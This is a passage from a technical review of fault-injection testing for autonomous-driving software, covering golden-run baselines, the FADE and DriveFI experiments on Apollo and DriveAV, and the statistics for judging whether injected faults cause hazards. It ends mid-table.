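Neither measure is reliably steadier than the other. With TransFuser, lane keeping varied much more than distance, but when Osikowicz and colleagues tested its successor, collisions with vehicles varied much more than lane departures. This may be partly because they counted separate departures, while Amini and colleagues averaged the distance from the lane centre over the run. Testers therefore need to measure how much their chosen metric varies in their own setup.

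Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found a physically impossible event in only one, where the streets disappeared under the car. In the rest, the controller became unstable or the runs differed in plausible ways, such as hitting a car in one and missing it in another. Discarding golden runs like these as simulator glitches would make the system look steadier than it is and harmless faults look more damaging.

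### Synchronising the simulation

Kayotee reduces the variation with an "event-driven synchronization" module, which coordinates the simulator, the driving system and the tools that monitor safety. In such a scheme, a component starts its next step when it receives a signal that the data it needs is ready, rather than at a time set by its own clock, so the planner waits if a camera frame is late.

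Synchronisation doesn't make the runs identical. Jha and colleagues aimed for the speeds, positions and other values of moving objects to roughly follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. They then compared each monitored value in an injected run with its range in the golden runs of the same scenario, and combined this with an outlier test based on the spread of the middle half of the values. They published no figures for the remaining variation.

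Synchronisation can also hide timing faults. Suppose a fault makes perception take 300 ms instead of 50 ms. A real car at 20 m/s would travel an extra 5 m before the result arrived, but in a simulator that pauses until the result arrives, the delay has no effect. To test for such faults, the simulator must keep its clock running while the driving system computes, in both golden and injected runs.

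### One golden run, many golden runs or matched pairs

One golden run is enough if the simulation is deterministic, which testers can check by repeating the run. If two golden runs of a scenario differ by 3 m in closest-approach distance, a 2 m drop in an injected run is weak evidence that the fault reduced the distance.

Many golden runs show testers how much results normally vary. Amini and colleagues measure variation as the largest value minus the smallest, which for golden runs is the width of the golden range. Adding runs can widen this range but never narrow it, so an injected run that falls outside the range of ten golden runs may fall inside the range of fifty.

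In a matched pair, each injected run has its own golden run with the same seeds, weather and starting positions. Pairing is most useful when these conditions vary a lot within a campaign. Suppose the smallest gap has a standard deviation of 5 m across different versions of a scenario, but only 0.5 m across repeats of one version. If a harmless fault is tested by comparing runs of different versions, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

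$$\sqrt{2\,(5^2 + 0.5^2)} \approx 7.1\ \text{m}$$

For a matched pair, the 5 m variation between versions cancels out, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 m. A fault that reduces the gap by 2 m would stand out in a matched comparison but be hard to detect in an unmatched one. If repeats of the same version also varied by 5 m, pairing would only reduce the standard deviation from 10 m to 7.1 m.

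The two runs in a matched pair should also agree until the fault is injected, which provides a simple check. If the gaps already differ by 2 m at that point, the fault can't have caused the difference. If the simulator can save its state, starting both runs from the moment of injection removes some of this variation, though they may still drift apart afterwards.

The best design probably combines several golden runs with several injected runs for each version of the scenario. Repeating runs takes a lot of time. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a preliminary check of at least 30 scenarios, run ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes a run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests would vary noticeably. The classifiers' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 82% to 96%, so such a classifier could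 show where extra golden runs are most needed.

### Looking for properties that hold in every golden run

Testers who trace errors inside the software face the same problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2017), in *IPA*, recorded golden traces of ordinary multithreaded programs and found that these fault-free traces differed by 10% on average. A line-by-line comparison of a golden trace with an injected run would count all such differences as errors.

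Instead of comparing runs directly, Winter, Chan and colleagues look for likely invariants, which are properties that hold in every observed fault-free run. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* gives the example of four threads adding tasks to a list. The order of the tasks changes from run to run, so the lists don't match. But after a thread adds task 0, the list always contains task 0, so a run that breaks this rule has probably suffered an error.

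In all six programs that Chan and colleagues tested, the set of likely invariants settled within five runs. When they then injected 1,000 faults of each type into each program, the share that broke at least one invariant ranged from about 10% in a program that prices stock options to 97% in a sorting program. Checking invariants therefore misses most faults in some programs. Using invariants for smaller blocks of code isn't an easy remedy, since Winter and colleagues found that these hadn't settled after 20 runs.

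A golden range is a simple likely invariant, such as "the gap stays above 12 m in this scenario". A conditional version, such as "the gap is at least 12 m whenever the speed is above 15 m/s", would be more informative because it allows the car to stop close behind another in a queue. But neither Chan nor Winter and colleagues tested driving software. A broken invariant also shows only that the drive was unusual.

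### FADE and the fault-free check

Tian and colleagues designed FADE to separate violations that a sensor fault causes from those that would have happened anyway. Their rule is

$$\text{violation due to the fault} = V_f \wedge \neg V_o$$

where $V_f$ means that the car broke at least one safety rule with the fault, and $V_o$ that it broke at least one in the same scenario without it. The safety rules cover four kinds of violation:

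- The car collides with something.
- It speeds or runs a red light.
- It blocks or interrupts another road user, compared with how that road user moves in the fault-free run.
- It fails to reach the destination that it reaches in the fault-free run.

The last two use the golden run in their definition as well as in the check. If the fault-free car drives badly, it sets a low standard for both.

FADE includes 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault. Each type has adjustable parameters, such as the length and angle of raindrop streaks on a lens. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, searches for dangerous settings. It favours those that shorten the minimum time to collision or increase the trajectory difference

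$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sqrt{(x_f^t-x_o^t)^2+(y_f^t-y_o^t)^2}$$

where $(x_f^t, y_f^t)$ is the car's position at time step $t$ with the fault and $(x_o^t, y_o^t)$ its position without it. The search stops when the best four settings stay the same for three generations. FADE counts a fault type as dangerous in a scenario only if more than five settings cause a violation.

Tian and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving system in 100 scenarios per fault type and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of violations for some faults.

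| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | – |
| Blur | 25.0 | – |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Noise from faulty circuits | 33.3 | 51.0 |
| Loss of laser beams | – | 60.8 |
| Interference from other cars' lidar | – | 78.6 |

Apollo performed well with a misaligned camera but badly with a misaligned lidar. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar to locate obstacles and uses the camera mainly to classify them, so the camera can't correct the wrong positions that a misaligned lidar gives. Strong light that affected both sensors at once also caused many more violations, because neither sensor could compensate for the other.

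A shift in the camera's white balance caused 9.4 violations on average, all involving traffic lights. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green for red and stop, while a yellowish one made it mistake yellow for green and drive through. Closest-approach distance and lane deviation could easily fail to reveal either error if no other traffic was near.

All these numbers come from a search for harmful settings, so they don't show how often a randomly misted or blurred camera would cause trouble. When Tian and colleagues chose the same number of settings at random, they found fewer violations.

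They also tried five of the faults on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, they selected ten violations from the simulations and tried to reproduce them, and did this five times with new selections. On average, they reproduced 60% of the violations with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a turned lidar, 80% with a moved lidar and 92% with strong light.

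FADE's simulations are convincing because they include a fault-free check, but the paper describes no physical drives past the same boxes with clean, correctly aligned sensors. The physical tests' agreement with simulation is encouraging, but without this control it is unclear how many failures came from the fault and how many from the switch to a real vehicle and cardboard obstacles.

### How a single pair can blame a harmless fault

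FADE's rule works perfectly if the simulation is deterministic. If it isn't, a golden run can pass by luck. Suppose the system fails in a random 5% of runs, and a fault has no effect at all. The chance that the golden run passes and the injected run fails is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$$

so 4.75% of pairs blame a harmless fault. For a failure rate of $p$, the share is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 25% when half the runs fail, as they did on the Town02-v2 route.

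The opposite result, in which the golden run fails and the injected run passes, is equally likely with a harmless fault. This offers a way to correct the error. If the fault raises the failure rate from $p$ to $q$, the expected difference between the two kinds of pair is

$$(1-p)q - p(1-q) = q - p$$

which is exactly the increase in the failure rate. Testers should therefore count the pairs in both directions and subtract. FADE skips scenarios in which the fault-free car fails, so it can't make this correction, and it also misses faults that make an already dangerous scenario worse.

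FADE's requirement of more than five harmful settings makes up for having only one golden run in some scenarios but not in others. Suppose FADE tests 20 settings of a harmless fault, with independent outcomes. If the system fails in 5% of runs without a fault, the chance that more than five settings fail is about 0.03%. In a borderline scenario where it fails in 40% of runs without a fault, that chance is 87%. The single golden run would pass 60% of the time, so FADE would wrongly attribute the failures to the harmless fault in about 52% of such scenarios.

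The published results suggest that non-determinism wasn't a major problem for Apollo. Mist and camera misalignment caused fewer than one violation per 100 scenarios on average. If chance failures had been common, some would have been attributed to these mild faults too. The 95 violations for a turned lidar are therefore very unlikely to be due to non-determinism.

### Distance from the golden trajectory

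FADE's trajectory difference adds up the distance between the ego vehicle's positions in the faulty and golden runs at each time step, so it counts delays as well as changes of path. At ten steps a second, a fault that keeps the vehicle 10 m behind its golden position for 30 seconds on a clear road produces a total of 3,000 m, although nobody is in danger. A fault that makes the vehicle drift up to 2 m towards oncoming traffic and back within three seconds produces at most 60 m.

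Small differences can also be serious. If the car clears a parked lorry by 0.3 m in the golden run, moving 0.3 m closer is enough to hit it. As with time to collision, Tian and colleagues use this formula only to guide the search. A tester who used it to decide whether a run was safe would count harmless delays as violations.

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues use divergence to detect faults while the car is driving, when no golden run is available. Their system, DiverseAV, runs two copies of the driving software and sends them alternate sensor frames. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the copies should give similar steering, throttle and brake commands. If the commands differ by more than they do in fault-free driving, DiverseAV raises an alarm.

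Comparing two copies raised no alarms in fault-free runs. With faults in the GPU, its precision and recall were both 0.87, so about one alarm in eight was for a fault that didn't lead to a safety violation, and it missed about one in eight of the faults that did. Watching a single copy for sudden changes in its commands was much less accurate, with a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.52. Comparing two copies removes much of the normal variation in driving, but a large difference between their commands still doesn't prove that there is danger.

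## The DriveFI experiments

Jha and colleagues presented DriveFI at a dependability conference in June 2019. For each run, they measured the smallest gap to an obstacle ahead (min-CIPO) and the largest distance from the lane centre (max-LK), and compared both with the values from fault-free golden runs of the same scenario.

The experiments covered two driving systems. Nvidia's proprietary DriveAV drove three freeway scenarios in Nvidia's own simulator, DriveSim. Version 3.0 of Baidu's open-source Apollo drove three urban scenarios in CARLA. Both systems drove using two cameras and a lidar, without GPS. At 7.5 scenes a second, each DriveAV scenario has 500 scenes (about 67 seconds of driving) and each Apollo scenario has 2,400 (5 minutes 20 seconds).

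Jha and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times without a fault. They counted a run as hazardous if min-CIPO fell below 1.0 m or max-LK exceeded 0.80 m, and none of the 300 golden runs did either. They published detailed distances for one scenario per system:

| System | Road | Median min-CIPO | Median max-LK |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveAV | Freeway | 16 m | 0.019 m |
| Apollo | Urban | 11.19 m | 0.31 m |

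A lane deviation of 0.3 m is therefore ordinary for Apollo in its scenario but about 16 times the usual value for DriveAV, so each system needs its own baseline. The difference doesn't mean that DriveAV drives better, because the roads and simulators also differed.

### Bit flips in the graphics processor

The lowest-level campaigns flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. Jha and colleagues made 800 such runs in each freeway scenario, and at five minutes a run, each scenario took almost three days. They couldn't repeat this with Apollo because Apollo and their injector needed different versions of the GPU driver software.

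None of the 2,400 runs was hazardous, and both distances were distributed much as in the golden runs. The software crashed or hung in 7.35% of runs, or about 176. The fault silently corrupted the commands to the actuators in 1.9% of runs, or about 46, and only these runs support the finding that the car recovers from such corruption.

The perception figures are harder to interpret. According to the paper, 0.02% of the injected faults made the system misclassify an object, and 2% of those errors lasted more than one frame, up to a maximum of eight. But 0.02% of 2,400 runs is about half a run, so these must be percentages of something else, perhaps frames or objects. Jha and colleagues' conclusion that perception is more resilient than the other modules, because one sensor can make up for an error in another, is plausible, but these percentages don't establish it.

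### Wrong values in the software

The other campaigns overwrote variables that one software module passes to the next. In a fixed-value fault, the tester chooses both the variable and the wrong value in advance. There were 41 such fault types:

- A variable with known limits, such as the brake command, went to its maximum or minimum.
- A variable without limits, such as speed, doubled or halved. Jha and colleagues avoided larger changes because the driving system might have detected them.
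- A category changed to another one, so that a pedestrian became a vehicle or disappeared.

In a random fault, the injector picked the variable and the value at random. Both kinds of fault started at a random scene and lasted either one scene or 10 to 100 consecutive scenes (1.3 to 13 seconds).

No fault that lasted a single scene caused a hazard in these campaigns. Random faults lasting 10 to 100 scenes didn't either, but they brought the ego vehicle closer to other road users and further from the lane centre. The table shows the worst value over all runs:

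| Measure | Golden runs | Random faults lasting 10–100 scenes | Hazard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, smallest min-CIPO | 8.7 m | 8.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Apollo, largest max-LK | 0.34 m | 0.70 m | 0.80 m |
| DriveAV, smallest min-CIPO | 15.2 m | 12.6 m | 1.0 m |
| DriveAV, largest max-LK | 0.024 m | 0.43 m | 0.80 m |

Apollo came within 10 cm of the lane limit while staying 8 m from the obstacle ahead, so measuring only the distance to the obstacle would not have shown how close the car was to a hazard.

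The paper's text reverses the DriveAV results, calling the fall in min-CIPO an increase and the rise in max-LK a decrease. The error is in the wording rather than the numbers, because the min-CIPO of 15.2 m is below the golden median of 16 m and the max-LK of 0.024 m is above the golden median of 0.019 m. The faults made DriveAV's driving worse on both measures.

Fixed-value faults lasting 10 to 100 scenes caused hazards. Apollo was vulnerable when the injector deleted obstacles or lane markings, while DriveAV mostly tolerated these faults. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to a separate neural network in DriveAV that detects drivable road. If a van is missing from the obstacle list, this network can still detect that the road ahead is blocked. They also credit object tracking and the freeway scenes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra network. They ranked the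 modules by a "module vulnerability factor", the share of runs with a distance outside the golden range.

The paper's description of these campaigns contains other contradictions. It gives 84 campaigns per scenario, then refers to "the 43 campaigns", then lists campaigns that add up to 84. The list assigns 41 campaigns to long random faults, but those have no fixed types, so the 41 probably belong to single-scene fixed-value faults. One paragraph reports no hazards from long random faults, and the next reports a few. The second probably means long fixed-value faults, since it is about fixed values. These look like editing mistakes, but they leave the number of runs behind each result uncertain.

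### How braking undid a throttle fault

In one DriveAV run, the injector corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive scenes, or 4 seconds. The car sped up, and the driving system responded by braking more than it had in the golden runs. Jha and colleagues call this compensation and measure it by adding up the brake commands:

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k^{\text{fault}} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k^{\text{golden}}$$

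Here $b_k$ is the brake command at scene $k$. $C$ rises while the car brakes harder than in the golden run and stays level once the commands match again. In this run, $C$ rose until scene 232, about 31 seconds into the drive, and then levelled off. The car made similar corrections after faults in the brake and steering commands.

$C$ measures braking effort, not safety. It excludes speed the car loses by easing off the throttle, and it can level off after a collision or near miss as well as after a safe recovery.

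The car also needs enough room to compensate for a fault. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a van at the same constant speed when a throttle fault adds 1 m/s² of acceleration for 4 seconds. The gap shrinks by 8 m during the fault. If the car then brakes at 2 m/s², it takes 2 seconds to lose the extra 4 m/s, and the gap shrinks by another 4 m. A car that started 16 m behind the van ends up 4 m behind it, but one that started 11 m behind hits it.

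In an Apollo run, 30 scenes of full throttle starting at scene 400 ended in a hazard because the car had too little time to stop. DriveAV recovered from a fault of the same length. The paper also reports that in Apollo "only 20 injected faults" in the throttle led to unsafe states, which could mean 20 runs or 20 consecutive scenes.

### Choosing faults with a Bayesian network

A brief hardware fault is more likely to corrupt one scene than 30, but single-scene faults at random moments had caused no hazards. Jha and colleagues therefore looked for moments when one wrong value would be enough to cause a hazard. Testing every possible fault was impractical because 41 fault types in 2,400 scenes make 98,400 faults per scenario, which would take 615 days at nine minutes a run.

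Instead, they predicted each fault's effect with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software. For example, the planner's throttle request influences the throttle command, which influences the car's speed in the next scene. The network covers three consecutive scenes. It models each variable $x$ as a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, written $\pi(x)$:

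$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\boldsymbol{\mu}_x^{T}\,\pi(x),\ \sigma_x\big)$$

The procedure has six steps:

1. Learn the weights $\boldsymbol{\mu}_x$ and the spread $\sigma_x$ from recorded drives. Golden runs alone aren't enough, because some variables hardly change in normal driving. The training data therefore include runs with random faults, 20 to 50 for each fault.
2. Make a golden run of the scenario and store the variables at every scene.
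3. Pick a scene and a fault, such as full throttle. Set that variable to the wrong value in the network and remove the arrows that lead into it.
4. Fill in the golden values for the variables that the fault can't affect.
5. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next scene, and from these the distance the car would need to stop.
6. Select the fault if the safety potential, the distance available minus the distance needed to stop, was positive in the golden run but would be zero or less with the fault.

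Removing the arrows in step 3 makes the calculation causal. In normal driving, full throttle suggests that the planner has found a clear road. Without this step, the network could wrongly infer a clear road from an injected full throttle.

The golden values in step 4 simplify the prediction because the stored run already contains the car's speed and surroundings at that scene. The network only has to estimate what the wrong value would change in the next 0.133 seconds.

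Suppose the stored run has the car at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 13 m ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so the safety potential is +0.5 m. If the network predicts that a throttle fault would raise the speed to 10.3 m/s, the car would need 13.3 m and the safety potential would be about −0.3 m, so the procedure selects this fault. With 40 m of clear road, the same fault would have to raise the speed to almost 18 m/s in a single scene to make the safety potential negative, which is impossible.

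The method depends on the injected run matching the golden run up to the chosen scene. If the pedestrian steps out half a second later than in the golden run, the fault is injected too early. The paper predicts the distance needed to stop but does not separately predict the distance available. The golden run's value is a reasonable substitute over one scene, since the fault has had little time to change the car's position.

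### The faults it selected

Jha and colleagues tried Bayesian selection on Apollo's three urban scenarios but not on DriveAV. The method selected 561 faults. They injected these one at a time in the simulator, and 460 (82%) caused hazards. They classify 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian and 5% as lane violations.

The selected faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. One scenario contributed none, because all the other traffic was in a different lane. In another, the procedure selected faults that deleted or misclassified the pedestrian in scenes where the pedestrian first entered Apollo's model of the road, and faults that commanded acceleration in scenes where the car began to brake. The third scenario had similar critical scenes and also some in turns. Apollo tends to follow the vehicle in front if lane markings disappear, so losing them was dangerous in a turn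 with no vehicle ahead.

Of the selected faults, 24% were in throttle commands, 18% in inputs to the PID controller, and 15% in the obstacle class after sensor fusion. The procedure never selected 56% of the fault types. One of these was a wrong object class from the camera alone, which the lidar could presumably correct.

These fault types had done no harm when injected at random moments, so the harm depended on timing. The 460 hazardous faults are about one in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios, so a random search could easily miss them.

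The 82% is the share of selected faults that were dangerous, so it doesn't measure how many of the dangerous faults the procedure found. Jha and colleagues write that it found all the critical faults, but checking this would require simulating a sample of the faults it rejected in each scenario. The other 101 selected faults caused no hazard. This can happen because the stopping distance assumes comfortable braking, and a car that brakes harder can still stop in time.

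The claimed speed-up of 3,690 times is also too large. The paper divides the 615 days an exhaustive search would take by the 4 hours that the selection took. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, whereas the selection covered three, so the exhaustive search would take 1,845 days. The 4 hours also leave out the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Correcting both figures gives a speed-up of about 760 times. If the training data needed 20 to 50 runs for each of the 41 fault types, at nine minutes a run, including that time reduces the speed-up to between 120 and 240 times, which is still large. Elsewhere, the paper puts the exhaustive search at 272 days without explaining the difference.

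A table in the paper gives hazard rates of 0.36 and 0.20 for the two scenarios with critical faults, neither of which agrees with 82%. These are probably a copying error, because they are the same numbers as the percentages of possible faults selected in those scenarios, in reverse order.

### Why median lane deviation did not change

With the selected faults, Apollo's median min-CIPO fell from 11.19 m to 0.32 m, while its median max-LK stayed the same. A reader who saw only the max-LK result might conclude that the faults were harmless.

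There are two reasons for this. Most of the selected faults made the car accelerate or fail to brake, and a car can hit a pedestrian without leaving the centre of its lane. Some faults did push the car out of its lane, but about 23 of the 561 runs (4%) ended in a lane violation. That is too few to show up in the median, which can stay the same even if almost half the runs change.

Min-CIPO, conversely, can miss lane departures. If the lane markings disappear in a turn, the car can leave its lane with no vehicle ahead to measure a distance to. Without max-LK, Jha and colleagues would probably have counted many of those 23 runs as safe. They found those runs by counting how many exceeded the 0.80 m limit, which reveals rare departures that a median hides.

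### Collisions with a gap above zero

Jha and colleagues describe every run below the 1.0 m line in their plot of Apollo's min-CIPO values as a collision, but half of the runs with selected faults had a recorded gap of at least 0.32 m.

The overall accident rate gives an estimate of how many runs this affects. Across all three scenarios, about 78% of the selected faults led to what the paper classifies as accidents. If the plotted scenario had the same rate, 78% of its runs fell below 1.0 m and 50% were at or below 0.32 m. The difference, 28% of runs, would have recorded gaps between 0.32 m and 1.0 m but still counted as collisions.

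Some of these may have been collisions that happened between two samples, and in others a fault may have corrupted the logged distance. The rest would be near misses or safe stops. The distances alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the 460 hazards are best read as runs that crossed a limit, including an unknown number of collisions.

The sampling rate affects the comparison with the golden runs much less. The median gap fell by almost 11 m, about eight times the distance the car covers between samples at 10 m/s. Sampling min-CIPO 7.5 times a second is therefore precise enough to show that the faults brought the car far closer to obstacles, but not whether it touched them.

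### Later experiments

Jha (2021), in *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild*, still described the effect of random transient faults on vehicle safety as "almost negligible". The DiverseAV experiments a year later used a different driving program and riskier scenarios. In them, Jha and colleagues recorded two accidents in 1,500 runs with transient GPU faults and 17 in 1,539 runs with permanent ones. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that random flips in stored network weights also did little harm, but carefully chosen flips caused lane departures in most runs.

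## Statistical comparison with golden runs

The faults that DriveFI selected left Apollo's median max-LK unchanged, yet about 4% of those runs ended in a lane violation. Both results can be true because the median and the violation rate measure different things. A tester may want to know whether a fault shifted a metric across all runs, whether a particular run was abnormal, or how often the fault causes a hazard.

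| Question | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Did the metric shift? | Rank test with an effect size, or a comparison of matched pairs | The runs, or the pairs, are independent |
| Was this run abnormal? | Comparison with the golden range or the golden quartiles | With a harmless fault, the run would behave like one more golden run |
| How often does the fault cause a hazard? | Count of hazards with an exact interval | The runs are independent, and the faults are a random sample of those of interest |

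### Detecting a shift

Jha and colleagues report that long random faults made both of DriveFI's distances "statistically different" from the golden runs, but they don't name the test they used. The Mann–Whitney test would be a suitable choice. It compares every injected run with every golden run and counts how often the injected run has the smaller gap. For $m$ injected runs with gaps $x_i$ and $n$ golden runs with gaps $y_j$, the result is

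$$A = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[x_i<y_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i=y_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. $A$ is 0.5 if neither group tends to have smaller gaps, and 1 if every injected run came closer than every golden run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 0.5 if the fault had no effect. Only the order of the gaps matters, so the infinite min-CIPO of an empty road causes no trouble.

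$A$ is also an effect size, called the Vargha–Delaney measure. *SimFusion* (2026), a paper on testing driving systems in simulation, cites it. Testers need an effect size because a p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the change. Suppose a fault shortens the gap by 2 cm in a scenario where the gap's standard deviation is 50 cm. $A$ is then 0.51. The test would almost certainly miss this change with 50 runs in each group and very probably detect it with 20,000, but 2 cm hardly matters in either case.

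Reporting the change in metres also helps, and a bootstrap gives an interval for it. The tester draws 50 runs at random from the 50 golden runs, allowing repeats, does the same with the injected runs, and records the difference between the two medians. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. This works well for medians but badly for extremes, because a redrawn sample can never contain a gap smaller than the smallest one observed.

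The smallest and largest values also depend on the number of runs. If a harmless fault is injected in 800 runs and the baseline has 50, the smallest gap will be among the injected runs 94% of the time. In DriveFI, Apollo's smallest gap was 8.7 m in the golden runs and 8.0 m under long random faults, which is weak evidence of harm unless the two groups were about equally large. The largest lane deviation rose from 0.34 m to 0.70 m. The number of runs is less likely to explain this rise, because the golden runs' median of 0.31 m was already close to their maximum.

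All these comparisons assume that both groups faced the same mix of scenarios. Road tests can't guarantee this, so *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) first locates the differences between the scenarios and then calibrates the performance metrics. In simulation, the tester can compare injected and golden runs within each scenario.

### Testing matched pairs

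When runs are matched in pairs, the tester should analyse the difference within each pair. The simplest method is the sign test, which counts how many differences are negative. A harmless fault would shrink the gap in about half of the pairs, so if the gap shrank in 18 of 20, the p-value is 0.0004.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is usually more sensitive than the sign test because it also uses the sizes of the differences. But it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their median, whether or not the fault is harmful. A fault that usually does nothing and occasionally causes a crash violates this assumption, so the sign test is safer in that case.

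For a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a hazard occurred, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two runs disagree. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, 15 had a hazard only in the injected run and 5 had one only in the golden run. The estimated increase in the hazard rate is (15 − 5)/200, or 5 percentage points. If the fault did not affect the hazard rate, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

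If the tester repeats the golden and fault-injected runs several times for each version of the scenario, averaging each set of repeats before comparing them gives one difference per version. Treating the repeats as separate pairs would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Why rare catastrophes can go unnoticed

Suppose a fault causes a collision in 4% of runs and has no effect on the others. With 500 golden runs and 500 injected runs, the injected group has 20 collisions and the golden group has none. The median barely moves, and $A$ is only 0.52. The Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.27, so a tester who relied on it would find no significant effect.

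Fisher's exact test, which compares the numbers of collisions, gives a p-value of less than two in a million for the same data. The rank test is less sensitive here because it tests for a general tendency towards smaller gaps, and 96% of the runs show none. Testers should therefore always count hazards as well, even if the typical run has hardly changed.

### Judging a single run

To label individual runs in Kayotee, Jha and colleagues combined the golden range with a rule based on the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the golden values. The usual version of this rule treats a value as an outlier if it lies outside

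$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,\text{IQR},\ \ Q_3 + 1.5\,\text{IQR}\,\big]$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. If the metric follows a normal distribution, this flags about 0.7% of fault-free runs. One freak golden run hardly affects the limits, whereas it can stretch the golden range a long way. For a strongly skewed metric, though, the false-alarm rate can be much higher.

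The Kayotee paper doesn't specify the multiplier or how the two rules combine. Suppose the golden gaps have quartiles of 15.7 m and 16.2 m and a minimum of 15.2 m. With a multiplier of 1.5, the IQR rule puts the lower limit at 14.95 m. A run with a gap of 15.0 m falls outside the golden range but within the IQR limit, so its label depends on whether a value has to break one rule or both.

The false alarm rate also rises with the number of variables monitored. Kayotee labels a fault as activated if any monitored value is abnormal, and as masked otherwise. Suppose a tester monitors 20 variables that vary independently and flags a run if any variable falls outside its range in 50 golden runs. Each variable would fall outside its range in 3.9% of fault-free runs, so about 55% of fault-free runs would count as activated.

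### The module vulnerability factor and its false alarms

DriveFI's module vulnerability factor (MVF) applies the golden range to the two driving metrics. It is the share of injected runs whose min-CIPO is below the smallest golden value or whose max-LK is above the largest:

$$\text{MVF} = \frac{\text{runs with min-CIPO} < g_{\min}\ \text{or max-LK} > h_{\max}}{\text{all injected runs}}$$

Here $g_{\min}$ is the smallest min-CIPO and $h_{\max}$ the largest max-LK among the golden runs. Even a harmless fault gives an MVF above zero. With 50 golden runs, a run with a harmless fault is effectively a 51st. Each of the 51 is equally likely to have the smallest gap, so the injected run has it with probability 1/51, just under 2%. The same holds for the largest lane deviation. Adding the two gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2/51, or 3.9%, and the rate is lower if some runs break both limits.

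This is an average over all the sets of 50 golden runs that the tester might have made. The rate for the set actually in use may be higher, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that small reference sets occasionally raise far too many alarms. Let $q$ be the probability that a further fault-free run has a smaller gap than any run in the set. For $q$ to be this large, all 50 golden runs must have missed the lowest part of the distribution, which has probability $(1-q)^{50}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

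$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

The tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate on one metric is no higher than 5.8%. A similar calculation for both metrics together gives a limit of 9.1%. These limits hold for any shape of distribution because the share of a population between two ranked sample values follows a known beta distribution, as Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* explains. But the sample must still be random, as *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals* points out. Fifty golden runs from one afternoon may not represent injected runs made over the following weeks.

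For Apollo, Jha and colleagues report an MVF of 46% for the steering angle, 43% for lane classification, 10% for obstacle classification and 7% for the throttle. False alarms can't plausibly explain the steering and lane results. The obstacle result is just above the 9.1% limit. The throttle result is below it, so it could come from a harmless fault and an unlucky set of golden runs.

The paper doesn't report the number of runs behind each percentage, which would help to settle this. On run counts, it reports only that the injector repeated each fault 20 to 50 times to produce training data. If the 7% is 2 runs out of 30, the 95% interval is 0.8% to 22%. If it is 10 out of 150, the interval is 3.2% to 11.9%. The paper also doesn't specify whether each scenario had its own golden range, which is necessary when normal gaps differ between scenarios.

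All the modules share the same golden runs, so their false alarms aren't independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same dependence for any set of tests with a common reference sample. If the smallest golden gap happened to be unusually large, every module's MVF would be too high. Scoring a second batch of fault-free runs against the first would directly measure the MVF without a fault.

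A high MVF doesn't necessarily mean danger. DriveAV's lane deviation never exceeded 2.4 cm in the golden runs, so a run that reached 2.5 cm would count as much as one that ended in a collision.

### Estimating the hazard rate

If $x$ of $n$ independent runs end in a hazard, the observed rate is $x/n$, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing $x$ or more hazards is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing $x$ or fewer is 2.5%. In the later DiverseAV experiments, 2 accidents in 1,500 runs with transient GPU faults give an interval of 0.02% to 0.48%, and 17 accidents in 1,539 runs with permanent faults give 0.6% to 1.8%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent.

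With no hazards at all, only the upper limit is of interest. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no hazard in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies it to DriveFI's random faults:

| Runs without a hazard | Upper limit for the hazard rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
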